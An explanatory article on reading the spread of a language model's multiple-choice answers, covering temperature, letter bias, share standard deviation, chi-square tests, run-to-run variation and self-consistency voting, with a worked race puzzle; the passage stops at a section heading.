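# What the spread of a language model's multiple-choice answers shows: guessing, fixation on one option, and consistent error

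## How a model comes to choose an option

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. Researchers often test such models with multiple-choice questions because software can mark the answers automatically. A model can give different answers to the same question. If someone asks it one question a hundred times, or a hundred questions once each, the number of times it chooses each option gives a distribution. The standard deviation of those counts measures how unevenly the answers are spread across the options. A high value over many independent answers is good evidence that the model is not guessing evenly among the options, but it doesn't show why the model favors some of them. Researchers have interpreted such uneven distributions as knowledge, as a preference for certain letters, and as systematic error.

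The example is a small puzzle. Dana finishes a race ahead of Eli, who finishes ahead of Finn. Gus finishes behind Dana but ahead of Eli. Who comes second?

- A. Finn
- B. Eli
- C. Gus
- D. Dana

The finishing order is Dana, Gus, Eli, Finn, so Gus is the *gold answer*, the option the answer key marks as correct. The other three options are *distractors*. Some are more tempting than others, because anyone who stops after the first sentence about the race will pick Eli. Each option also has a *content* (here, a name) and a *letter*, which is the label and position the test gives that content. Moving Gus to A changes the gold answer's letter but not the puzzle. Confusing content with letter causes much of the difficulty in reading answer distributions, since a recorded "C" means Gus under one ordering and Finn under another.

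### From scores to a choice

A model handles text in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or single characters. At each step it computes a score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the *temperature*, a number that the user can set on many models. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

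Suppose the prompt asks for a single letter, and the scores for A, B, C and D are 1, 2, 3 and 0. Leaving all other tokens aside, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Temperature | A (Finn) | B (Eli) | C (Gus) | D (Dana) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 16.7% | 27.6% | 45.5% | 10.2% |
| 1 | 8.7% | 23.7% | 64.4% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.5% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

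The formula is undefined at temperature zero, so in practice that setting means always taking the token with the highest score instead. The ranking of the options is the same in every row, but the lower-ranked ones are drawn more often in some rows than in others.

Temperature can have a large effect on how consistently a model answers real test questions. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) put each question of MMLU-Redux, a four-option test of general knowledge, to several models ten times, keeping the options in the same order. They counted a model as "SURE" of a question when at least nine of the ten answers agreed. Llama-3-8B-instruct, a small open model, was SURE on 79% of questions at temperature 0.3 and on 50% at temperature 1, while its average accuracy fell only from 0.645 to 0.616. For the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, the SURE share fell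 only from 98% to 94%. A measure of how concentrated a model's answers are is therefore hard to interpret without the temperature, and changing the temperature affects some models far more than others.

### Two ways to read the answer

We can also find a model's choice without drawing an answer, by reading the probabilities of the letter tokens directly. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) instruct the model to output only a letter, take the scores for A, B, C and D at the end of the prompt, and apply softmax to those four. The most probable letter counts as the answer. A single pass gives the whole distribution, so it also shows how the remaining probability is divided among the other options. In the table's row for temperature 1, Gus has 64.4% and Eli has most of the remainder, rather than the remainder being spread evenly over three distractors.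 Song and Park also measure how the remainder is spread, but they use the measure only to compare whole tests, because its values for single questions hardly correlated between models.

The other readout lets the model write its reply and then extracts a letter from the text. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two readouts on MMLU, the large four-option test from which MMLU-Redux derives, with a prompt that asked for only a single letter. The most probable first letter differed from the letter in the written reply on 10.2% of questions for Mistral-7b-Instruct and on 56.8% for Gemma-7b-Instruct. This was partly because Gemma usually opened with the word "Answer:" before giving its choice, though reading a later token helped only slightly. Gemma scored 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written reply. These are small models from early 2024, and the exact rates are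 probably out of date, but the distribution of a model's answers still depends on the readout used.

Written reasoning widens the gap. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that first-token probabilities do not measure the final answer line that a model reaches after reasoning. Looking at the letter token on that final line does not fix the problem. Write r for a particular stretch of reasoning. The probability that the model ends on C is then

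P(C) = Σ P(r) · P(C | r)

with the sum running over all the reasoning the model might write. Once the text contains "Gus is therefore second, so the answer is", the letter C is nearly certain, however close the model came to writing something else three lines earlier. Most of the uncertainty lies in P(r), and the usual way to see it is to run the model repeatedly and tally the final answers.

With several leading commercial models, there is little alternative. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, reasoning is always on for these models, developers should omit the temperature setting, and a request that pre-writes the start of the model's reply returns an error. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that reasoning cannot be switched off in that model either. The model page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning levels from low to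 max, but no "none" setting. For an earlier generation of OpenAI's reasoning models, Microsoft's documentation lists temperature and token probabilities as unsupported. The letter-token readout can therefore be used mainly with open models and older ones.

### Why agreement at temperature zero shows little

Many evaluations run at temperature zero so that others can repeat the results. At that setting the model gives the option with the top score, however small its lead, so ten C's out of ten don't show that it is sure of C. If Eli's score in the example were 2.9 instead of 2, Gus, option C, would have a probability of 47.8% at temperature 1 and Eli 43.3%, and ten C's in a row would turn up about once in 1,600 attempts. At temperature zero they would turn up practically every time, so the ten answers provide little more evidence than a single one.

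Temperature zero does not quite guarantee identical output. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the engineers replaced the routines so that batch size no longer affected the arithmetic, all 1,000 outputs were identical. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tried one prompt on a smaller model in five batch settings, and only one produced output that differed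 from running the prompt alone, starting at token 58.

Such differences come from rounding, not random draws. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes them as last-digit changes that can flip the choice when the two top scores are close. This can happen at only one point in a one-letter answer, but at thousands of points in a long chain of reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that small early differences in reasoning models can grow into different chains of thought and change accuracy. Repeated runs of a reasoning model at temperature zero may thus vary noticeably, and for this reason *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, does not claim exact reproducibility. This variation reflects server load and near-ties, so a tally of the answers does not estimate the probabilities that the model assigned.

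Temperature zero also distorts averages over a test. *GYROval* (2026) relays this warning from the researcher Evan Miller, with figures for true/false questions that can be reconstructed as follows. Suppose the model's chance of a right answer varies evenly between 0 and 1 from question to question, so that the variance of those chances is 1/12. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0, which raises the variance to 1/4. The mean can shift too. If high chances are more common than low ones, with a density that rises linearly from zero, the expected score rises from 2/3 to 3/4, although the model is the same.

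### Three distributions

People speak of "the distribution of a model's answers" and may mean any of three things.

Asking one question many times with the options in the same order shows how consistently the model answers that exact prompt, provided the temperature is above zero. If the model mostly picks C, these runs can't show whether it favors the letter or the answer "Gus", because Gus is option C in every run.

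*One question, asked under many option orders.* Now each answer goes into two tallies, one by letter and one by content, and these can look completely different. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, put nine three-option questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 1,200 times each, with the options in random order. On three of the nine the model chose the same wrong content over 99% of the time, while the letters came out much more evenly. (Bradley had removed the passage that each question was about, so the rate of wrong answers is no guide to ordinary tests.)

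When many questions are asked once each, the answer texts change from question to question, so only the letters can be tallied. This tally depends heavily on the answer key. If the correct answers are spread equally over the four letters, a model that answers every question correctly will choose each letter 25% of the time, and a model that guesses blindly will do the same on average. If the key puts 40% of the correct answers at C, the model that answers everything correctly will choose C 40% of the time without any bias toward C.

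### Patterns to tell apart

*Uniform guessing* means choosing each option with equal probability, independently each time. *Letter collapse* means choosing the same letter whatever its content. A model gives a *stable wrong answer* when it chooses the same wrong content on repeated draws and under every ordering of the options, and a *stable correct answer* when it chooses the gold content under the same conditions. In a *split between two options*, the model switches between two options and mostly ignores the rest.

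The next table shows the tally each pattern would produce in 100 answers to the race puzzle. "Shuffled" means a set of orders in which every name appears equally often at every letter.

| Pattern | Original order | Shuffled, by content | Shuffled, by letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform guessing | about 25 on each option | about 25 on each name | about 25 on each letter |
| Letter collapse on C | 100 on C (Gus) | 25 on each name | 100 on C |
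| Stable wrong answer | 100 on B (Eli) | 100 on Eli | 25 on each letter |
| Stable correct answer | 100 on C (Gus) | 100 on Gus | 25 on each letter |
| Split between Eli and Gus | about 50 on B, 50 on C | about 50 on Eli, 50 on Gus | about 25 on each letter |

In the original order, letter collapse on C earns full marks and looks the same as a stable correct answer. The same ambiguity affects wrong answers. Pinhanez and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B, at temperature 1, was SURE and right on 78% of questions and SURE and wrong on 16%. Because the option order was fixed, these figures alone don't show how many of the 16% were stable wrong answers and how many came from favoring one letter. Real models also mix the patterns, for instance by sticking to the same content on easy questions and drifting toward one letter on hard ones.

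### What "confidently wrong" can mean

Suppose a model wrongly answers "Eli". Calling it "confidently wrong" could mean that it chooses Eli repeatedly, that it assigns a high probability to the token for Eli's letter, or that it writes "I am 95% sure".

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) describes a simple measure of repeated choice, the share of sampled answers that match the main answer, counting the main answer itself. If the main answer is Eli and seven of nine further samples also give Eli, the confidence is 8/10.

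Token probability depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had already given and changed only the surrounding prompt. The same answers had an average token score of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The chance that a right answer scored above a wrong one also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757. For stated confidence, that chance stayed at 0.702, so which signal looked better on average depended on the prompt. Their main score covers the words of short written answers, and the shift could be smaller for a single letter token.

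Stated confidence has a different weakness because it barely varies. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarizes results from Xiong and colleagues, who found that models mostly state values between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. When Kim and Kang supplied the answer and let the model write only a probability, that probability barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

*I-CALM* (2026) collects all three together. It takes the most common answer over several calls to GPT-4o mini and records the letter's token probability and the model's own stated figure. Those calls ran at temperature zero, so the vote adds little to a single call unless the prompt changed between them.

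The three senses can easily differ. In the near-tie above, a model at temperature zero picks Gus ten times out of ten with a token probability of 48%, and its stated confidence may well be 95%. A reasoning model can show the reverse pattern, where the final letter has a probability close to 1 in each run but half the runs end on Eli.

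## What the standard deviation of the choices measures

Suppose a model answers the race puzzle 20 times in the original order and picks Eli 18 times and Gus twice. The tally for A to D is 0, 18, 2, 0, where an even guesser would land somewhere near 5, 5, 5, 5. To put a number on the difference, divide each count by 20 to get the *option shares* (0, 0.9, 0.1, 0) and take their standard deviation. For K options with shares p(1) to p(K), this *share SD* is

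s = √[ (1/K) Σ (p(i) − 1/K)² ]

The shares add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/K. In the example, the squared deviations add up to 0.57. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 0.1425, and its square root is s = 0.38.

The standard deviation s is 0 when every option has the same share of the answers, and it is largest when one option takes every answer. In that case, one share lies 1 − 1/K above the mean and the other K − 1 shares lie 1/K below it, so the squared deviations add up to (K − 1)/K and s = √(K − 1)/K. This maximum is 0.433 for four options, 0.4 for five and 0.3 for ten. A value of 0.3 therefore means a strong preference on a four-option test, but on a ten-option test it means the model chose the same option every time.

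Some spreadsheet functions divide by K − 1 instead of K, which raises the result by 15% for four options. A more serious mistake is to code A, B, C and D as 1, 2, 3 and 4 and take the standard deviation of those numbers. The result is meaningless because the letters are only names, with no distances between them. A model that splits its answers evenly between A and D gets 1.5, while one that splits them evenly between B and C gets 0.5. A model that guesses evenly among all four options gets 1.12, and so does one that picks D five times in six and A otherwise, although their share SDs are 0 and 0.34.

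### Agreement and entropy

The share SD has a simple link to agreement. Multiplying out the squares gives

Σ (p(i) − 1/K)² = Σ p(i)² − 2/K + 1/K = Σ p(i)² − 1/K

The left side equals K·s², so

Σ p(i)² = K·s² + 1/K

The sum Σ p(i)² is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the tally, with replacement, match. For the 20 answers above it is 0.82, compared with 0.25 for evenly split choices. For a fixed number of options, the share SD carries the same information as this probability, so a high share SD shows only that the model tends to repeat the same choice.

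Entropy is the usual alternative. It is H = −Σ p(i) log p(i), and dividing by log K puts it on a scale from 0 (all answers on one option) to 1 (even choices), the reverse direction from the share SD. Song and Park use a normalised entropy of this kind on letter probabilities. The two measures agree at the extremes but can rank the cases between them differently:

| 20 answers | Share SD | Normalised entropy |
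| --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 10, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 14, 2, 2, 2 | 0.26 | 0.68 |

The second tally is slightly more concentrated when measured by the share SD, because squaring gives the most weight to the largest share. The first is clearly more concentrated when measured by entropy, because two options never occur in it. Entropy is better for measuring how many options a model still chooses, and the share SD is better for measuring how dominant its most common answer is. Neither measure shows whether that answer is correct.

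### How large a value guessing produces

Even a perfect guesser rarely gets exactly five answers per option, so s is above zero by luck alone. The chi-square test, the standard test for whether counts fit an expected pattern, says how far above. It compares each count with the expected count n/K, where n is the number of answers:

χ² = Σ (count(i) − n/K)² / (n/K) = n·K·Σ (p(i) − 1/K)² = n·K²·s²

Under uniform guessing, χ² averages K − 1. A typical s is therefore √(K − 1)/(K√n), the largest possible value divided by √n. For four options, χ² exceeds 7.81 about 5% of the time, which gives these values:

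| Answers | Typical s when guessing | s exceeded 5% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.097 | 0.156 |
| 100 | 0.043 | 0.070 |
| 200 | 0.031 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.022 |

With 20 answers, counts of 10, 5, 3 and 2 fall just under the 5% threshold, and counts of 9, 7, 3 and 1 fall just over it. The tally of 18 Elis and two Guses is far above it, with χ² = 20 × 16 × 0.1425 = 45.6. The chance that a guesser gives the same option for 18 or more of 20 answers is about 1 in 155 million.

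The share SD, s, is close to useless without the sample size, n, because the same s can mean very different things at different sample sizes. An s of 0.10 is expected from a guesser after 20 answers. After 100 answers, the same s gives a χ² of 16, which a guesser reaches about once in 900 tries, and after 1,000 answers it gives a χ² of 160.

The test also assumes independent answers, so it doesn't apply to repeated runs of one question at temperature zero. Twenty copies of the same answer give s = 0.433 and χ² = 60 regardless of why the model chose it.

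A large χ² is evidence only that a model is not guessing evenly among the options. Its answers may still be random. For example, a model that draws every answer at random with fixed probabilities of 5%, 85%, 5% and 5% will have a high share SD.

Over a whole test, the spread of a model's answers also reflects any unevenness in the answer key. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) applies the share SD formula to the letters of all answers together and calls the result the pooled SD. Zheng and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), considered such letter counts but decided against using them because the key may be uneven. In the 13,592 MMLU questions they used, the correct answer is A for 22.9%, B for 24.7%, C for 25.5% and D for 26.9%. A model that answered all of them correctly would have a pooled SD of only 0.014, but its χ² would be about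 45, practically the same as for 18 Elis out of 20. With that many answers, the test detects the key's slight unevenness and would "rule out guessing" for a reason unrelated to the model's preferences.

A small χ² doesn't prove guessing either. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026), which deals with students' tests, says of its own measure that a nearly even spread over the wrong options is only consistent with random guessing. Three equally common misunderstandings in a class would produce the same spread. But when most of a class picks the same wrong option, the teacher may be able to find a shared cause.

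### The same value for right and wrong answers

The formula for s doesn't use the answer key. If the model had picked Gus 18 times and Eli twice, the share SD would still be 0.38 and χ² would still be 45.6, but accuracy would be 90% instead of 10%. Anyone who reports the share SD also has to report accuracy.

Accuracy can't replace the share SD, though. A guesser gets two or fewer right answers out of 20 about 9% of the time, so the model's score of two doesn't rule out guessing, but its share SD does. If the two stray answers had gone to Dana instead of Gus, the model would have had no right answers, which happens to a guesser with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.003. A score that far below chance is itself evidence against guessing. It doesn't show that the model knows the right answer and avoids it, because a tempting distractor or a habit of choosing B would also produce a score of zero.

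Scores below chance can also come from missing answers. In *Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads*, Cherian, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave several models 840 five-option puzzles from Math Kangaroo, an international contest for schoolchildren. XGEN-MM-Phi3, a small open model, averaged 8%. Guessing would give about 20%, and the gap is too large to be luck over 840 puzzles. But the open models often ignored the instructions, and the scoring counted unreadable replies as failures, so the 8% is weak evidence of which options the model preferred.

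Repeated right answers don't prove knowledge, even when guessing can't explain them. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) correctly calculates that a guesser facing five options gets ten out of ten right with probability 0.0000001, and proposes ten right answers in ten trials as a reasonable requirement for calling a model knowledgeable. But a guesser has exactly the same probability of picking one particular wrong option ten times, and a model that always picks C meets the requirement on every question whose gold answer is C, as long as the options stay in the same order.

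A model's answers can have a large share SD even when the model shows little knowledge of the subject. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 four-option questions about water chemistry, with answers taken from the simulation program PHREEQC. When GPT-5.4 had to answer without the program, it chose A 20 times, B 109 times, C 42 times and D 29 times. That gives s = 0.175 and χ² = 97.7, which is far above the 5% threshold even though the questions come in related groups and are not fully independent. The answer key was only mildly uneven (63, 47, 48 and 42, for a χ² of 4.9) and can't explain the preference for B. The model scored only 27%. Assigning the same 200 letters to the questions at random would give an expected score of 24%, and the three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

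Claude Opus 4.6 could run the simulator, and scored 83.5%. It chose the four letters 59, 47, 48 and 46 times, so s = 0.026, a little below the typical value for a guesser with 200 answers. Over a whole test, then, the model that got most questions right had a lower share SD than the model that demonstrated hardly any knowledge, because the right answers to different questions are at different letters. Only repeated answers to a single question can show whether a model has settled on an answer to it.

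### Inferring from spread in practice

Puzzle evaluations mostly report accuracy and how much it varies between runs, rather than a standard deviation across options. A close example is *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023), which draws conclusions from uneven choices on a physics test. It compares ChatGPT's repeated answers with students' answers on 26 questions with 130 options in all. Students chose 19 of the options less than 5% of the time, while ChatGPT chose 61 of them that rarely. One option drew more than 70% of the students' answers to a question, compared with ten options for ChatGPT. The paper concludes that ChatGPT's answers were less spread out than the students', and that it got more questions consistently right or consistently wrong.

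The formulas support part of this. No question can have two options above 70%, so the ten options belong to ten different questions. A five-option question with one option at 70% has a share SD of at least 0.25, with the minimum occurring when the remaining answers are split evenly among the other four options. With only seven answers per question, a guesser would choose the same option five or more times on about 2% of questions, and doing so on ten of 26 would be practically impossible. ChatGPT was therefore not guessing evenly on those ten questions. The ten options include both right and wrong answers, so their high shares don't show on how many of the questions ChatGPT understood the graph.

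The comparison with students is weaker because the class tally combines many people's answers, while the ChatGPT tally comes from one model answering repeatedly. A class whose students hold firm but different opinions gives a low share SD, even if each student would answer the same way every time. Finding out whether ChatGPT is more consistent than a student would require giving the same student the test several times.

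Cherian and colleagues make another inference from spread in their study of children's puzzles, and they seem to get its direction wrong. They correlated the entropy of the children's answers on each puzzle with the models' results. The correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.10 and were mostly negative, from which they conclude that puzzles that divide children don't confuse the models much. But if a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, as in the study's comparison with puzzle difficulty, a negative correlation this weak means that the models did slightly worse on puzzles where the children's answers were more spread out.

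### The spread of scores over repeated runs

Studies of models often report a different standard deviation, the *run-to-run SD*, which is the standard deviation of accuracy across several runs of the entire test. A high run-to-run SD means that the model's score is unstable, but a high share SD on one question means that the model keeps choosing the same option, so confusing the two can reverse a conclusion.

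Let a(j) be the probability of a right answer to question j. If the answers are independent, a test of N questions has

run-to-run SD = √[ Σ a(j)(1 − a(j)) ] / N

Someone who guesses on 120 five-option puzzles has a(j) = 0.2 on every puzzle, which gives a standard deviation of √(0.16/120), or about 3.7 percentage points. Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing to the sum. For a given average accuracy, the standard deviation is highest when a(j) is the same for every question.

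OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 41.6% on the 120 children's puzzles for grades 1 and 2, with a run-to-run SD of 7.1 points, nearly double the value for guessing. Its accuracy was twice the chance level, so it was not guessing evenly. For grades 5 to 8, its SD was only 0.8 points at similar accuracies. The 7.1 points also exceed what independent answers should produce, since the formula gives a maximum of 4.5 points at 41.6% accuracy. An SD estimated from about five runs can exceed the maximum by that much by chance, though not often. Google's Gemini-Flash had an SD of 13.7 points on the 150 puzzles for grades 9 and 10, where the maximum is about 4. The team ran Gemini only twice, so its SD is the difference between two scores, about 19 points, divided by √2. A batch of refusals or unreadable replies in one run might explain that difference.

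These figures are for models from 2024. Even then, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 85% to 100% of the text-only puzzles in each grade group.

A low run-to-run SD doesn't show knowledge either. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) gave Gemini 3.6 Flash the questions and options from six video tests but withheld the videos. They ran each test five times and found little variation, although they judged that the model was "largely guessing among the options". The last column of the table shows the formula's upper limit, where every question is equally uncertain.

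| Test | Questions | Chance | Mean accuracy without video | Run-to-run SD | SD if equally uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NExT-QA | 4,996 | 20.0% | 40.3% | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| EgoSchema | 500 | 20.0% | 47.6% | 0.89 | 2.23 |
| LVBench | 1,549 | 25.0% | 40.4% | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| QBench-Video | 868 | 37.3% | 49.4% | 0.98 | 1.70 |
| Perception Test | 454 | 31.6% | 37.8% | 1.20 | 2.28 |
| Video-MME v2 | 3,200 | 12.8% | 26.7% | 0.16 | 0.78 |

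Much of the stability comes from the number of questions. On 4,996 questions, even a pure guesser's total would vary by only 0.57 points, because lucky and unlucky answers nearly cancel out. But all six SDs are also below the values in the last column. With only five runs, one low SD would be weak evidence, but six this low would be very unlikely if every question were equally uncertain. The model must have repeated its answers to many questions across runs, even though it had not seen the videos. Its accuracy was well above chance on most of the tests, which also suggests that it was using clues in the wording of the questions and options. "Guessing" here means answering without the evidence, so a model can be guessing and still have a high share SD on each question.

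A model's total score can also stay steady while many of its results on individual questions change. Zhang and colleagues reran GPT-5.1, an older model by late 2026, three times with access to the simulator, and the run-to-run SD was 4.1 points. They then sorted the 200 questions by how often the model answered each one correctly across four runs, including the original. The right-hand column shows the average result for someone guessing among four options.

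| Runs with the right answer | Questions, GPT-5.1 | Questions, pure guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 4 | 40 | 63 |
| 1 of 4 | 44 | 84 |
| 2 of 4 | 34 | 42 |
| 3 of 4 | 40 | 9 |
| 4 of 4 | 42 | 1 |

On 118 questions, 59% of the test, the result changed between runs. The total score changed far less because changes from wrong to right largely offset changes from right to wrong. The 42 questions that the model always got right are strong evidence against guessing, which would produce about one. The 40 that it always got wrong are much weaker evidence, since a guesser would have about 63. Zhang's team describes those 40 as a hard core that no rerun resolved. That is accurate for the four runs, but a question with a 25% chance of a right answer is missed in all four runs 32% of the time, so the model would probably get some of the 40 right in a few more runs.

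A question classed as "always wrong" may have received different wrong answers in different runs, because the classes record only whether each answer was correct. If the gold answer is C, four wrong answers might be A, B, D and A, with a share SD of 0.18, or B four times, with a share SD of 0.43. Someone choosing at random among the three wrong options, with equal probability, would pick the same one all four times in only 1 of 27 tries on average. Missing and unreadable answers also counted as wrong, so some of the failures may not have been choices at all. The original run alone had 17 such answers. To find out whether the model kept making the same mistake, we need to know which option it chose in each run.

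### One name for several formulas

The abbreviation RStd adds to the confusion. Zheng and colleagues use it for the standard deviation of *recalls*, where a letter's recall is the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is at that letter. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) keep that meaning in *SATA-BENCH*, a test whose questions have several correct options, and report an RStd of 6.79 percentage points for OpenAI's o3. They also report an "RSD", the standard deviation of accuracy per option divided by the mean accuracy, which is 0.06 for the same model.

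Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, credit their RStd to Zheng's paper but print a different formula, the share SD (s) divided by 1/K, or K·s. Its maximum for four options is 1.732 instead of 0.433. Their data contain no recalls, because they had models write questions and recorded where the right answer went. They report an RStd of 0.71 for Gemini 3 Pro, which corresponds to a share SD of 0.18. The chi-square values in their table confirm that they used the printed formula. With 1,000 questions per model, χ² should equal 1,000 × 0.71², or 504, and they report 508. Most of the other rows fit about as well.

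The two meanings can give different values for the same answers. If 40% of a test's correct answers are at C and 20% are at each other letter, a model that answers everything correctly has a recall of 100% for every letter, so Zheng's RStd is zero, while K·s is 0.35. Zheng's RStd is also zero for a model that gets every question wrong, however unevenly its answers are spread across the letters. Before comparing figures from two papers, a reader has to check which formula each one used and whether the result is a fraction or a percentage.

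## The view that repeated answers signal knowledge

A model may pick the same option repeatedly because it has worked out the answer. The argument for this view is that a puzzle usually has one right answer that can be reached in several ways, while mistakes can lead to many different answers. If ten chains of reasoning take different routes to the same option, that option is probably right. Comparing answers this way requires no answer key, so it could also help judge answers to questions that nobody has marked.

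### Voting among chains of reasoning

The best-known use of this idea is *self-consistency*, which Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They ran a model 40 times on each question at a temperature above zero and took the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. They expected this to work because faulty reasoning should be less likely than sound reasoning to produce the same answer repeatedly.

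Suppose that 40% of a model's chains on the race puzzle end on Gus, the correct answer, and the rest go wrong at random, with 20% ending on each of the other three names. In ten typical answers, Gus gets four votes and the others get two each, so Gus wins even though most of the answers are wrong. If instead every faulty chain stops after the first sentence about the race and ends on Eli, a single answer is right as often as before, but Eli typically wins the vote six to four. The table shows how often the vote picks Gus, with ties broken at random.

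| Where the wrong answers go | 1 answer | 5 answers | 100 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly to Eli, Finn and Dana | 40% | 51% | 99% |
| All to Eli | 40% | 32% | 2% |

With enough votes, the method returns whichever option the model is most likely to choose. The right answer therefore wins if its probability is above one half. Below that, it wins only if the errors scatter, as the method assumes. The two rows have the same single-answer accuracy but opposite outcomes. As Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) point out in *Which Answers Agree?*, predicting the accuracy of a vote also requires knowing which answers agree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that voting can still produce the right answer when a model is right only 30% of the time, provided its errors are diverse. It also lists accuracy as rising steadily with the number of samples, which is true of the first row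 but not the second.

Wrong answers can't spread out much on a multiple-choice question. If a model answers a four-option question correctly 30% of the time, the other 70% of its answers are split among three wrong options, and the right answer is no longer the most common if any of those options gets more than 30%. On a question with an open numerical answer, the 70% can spread over dozens of wrong numbers.

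Voting nevertheless helped on both open and multiple-choice questions in 2022, compared with a single chain that always took the most probable token. With PaLM-540B, a large Google model, it raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with open answers, and from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA, which has five options per question. On StrategyQA, accuracy rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. Its yes/no questions have only one wrong answer, so errors can't scatter, and the gain must come from questions where most of the sampled chains were right but the single chain was wrong.

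Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability that the model assigned to the chain. This made almost no difference (74.1% on GSM8K), because the model gave right and wrong chains similar probabilities. Agreement between chains therefore provided information about correctness that the probability of a single chain did not.

Errors don't always scatter. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that wrong answers coincide more often when a model reasons before answering, and *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurt two small models on most of 198 hard science questions. Even so, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive correlation between agreement and correctness in all twelve combinations of model and test, though none was above 0.6.

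### The consistency hypothesis

Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) turned the assumption into three testable statements in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*. Each statement uses a similarity score from 0 to 1 between two answers to the same question.

- *Sim-Correct:* a right answer is more similar to the other right answers than a wrong answer is.
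- *Sim-Separate:* right answers are more similar to each other than wrong answers are to each other.
- *Sim-Any:* a right answer is more similar to all the other answers, right or wrong, than a wrong answer is.

Only Sim-Any is useful without an answer key, since the other two require sorting the answers into right and wrong first.

On a multiple-choice question, two answers either match or don't, so their similarity is 1 or 0. Right answers always match each other and never match wrong ones, which makes Sim-Correct true by definition. Sim-Separate is also true unless every wrong answer falls on the same distractor. Sim-Any is the only one of the three that can easily fail. Write g for the share of answers on the gold option and w(i) for the share on each distractor. In a large tally, Sim-Any holds when

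g > Σ w(i)² / Σ w(i)

The right side is the average, over the wrong answers, of the share held by the option each one chose. In the first row of the voting example it is 20%, below Gus's 40%, so the statement holds. In the second row it is 60%, so the statement fails. Sim-Any can also hold when the vote picks a wrong answer. If Gus gets 40% of the answers, Eli 45%, Finn 10% and Dana 5%, the right side is 35.8%, which is below Gus's 40%, but Eli wins the vote. So evidence for the hypothesis is not quite evidence that the most common answer is right.

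Xiao and colleagues tested the statements on open-ended tasks: answering questions, summarizing articles and writing database queries. They collected 30 answers per question, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. They split each dataset into groups of questions and used a t-test in each group to check whether the average similarity was higher for right answers. Across whole datasets, the difference was in the predicted direction for all three statements on all eight datasets. Support was weaker for a model that had extra training on database queries, possibly because its wrong answers varied less.

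They also used an answer's average similarity to the other answers as a measure of confidence. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, a right answer scored above a wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 75% when they used average token probability. On Spider, a set of database queries, the figures were 76% and 62%.

The design probably makes the hypothesis look somewhat better supported than it is. Thirty answers form 435 pairs, which the t-test treats as independent even though each answer appears in 29 of them. Answers at temperature 1.5 are likely to be both more erratic and more often wrong, so mixing temperatures can produce the predicted pattern. The difference was larger with mixed temperatures than at a fixed 0.25. On CoQA, word overlap determined both how similar two answers were and whether an answer counted as right. The Spider result is more reliable on this point,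 because a query counted as right only if it returned the right data.

### Repeating multiple-choice questions

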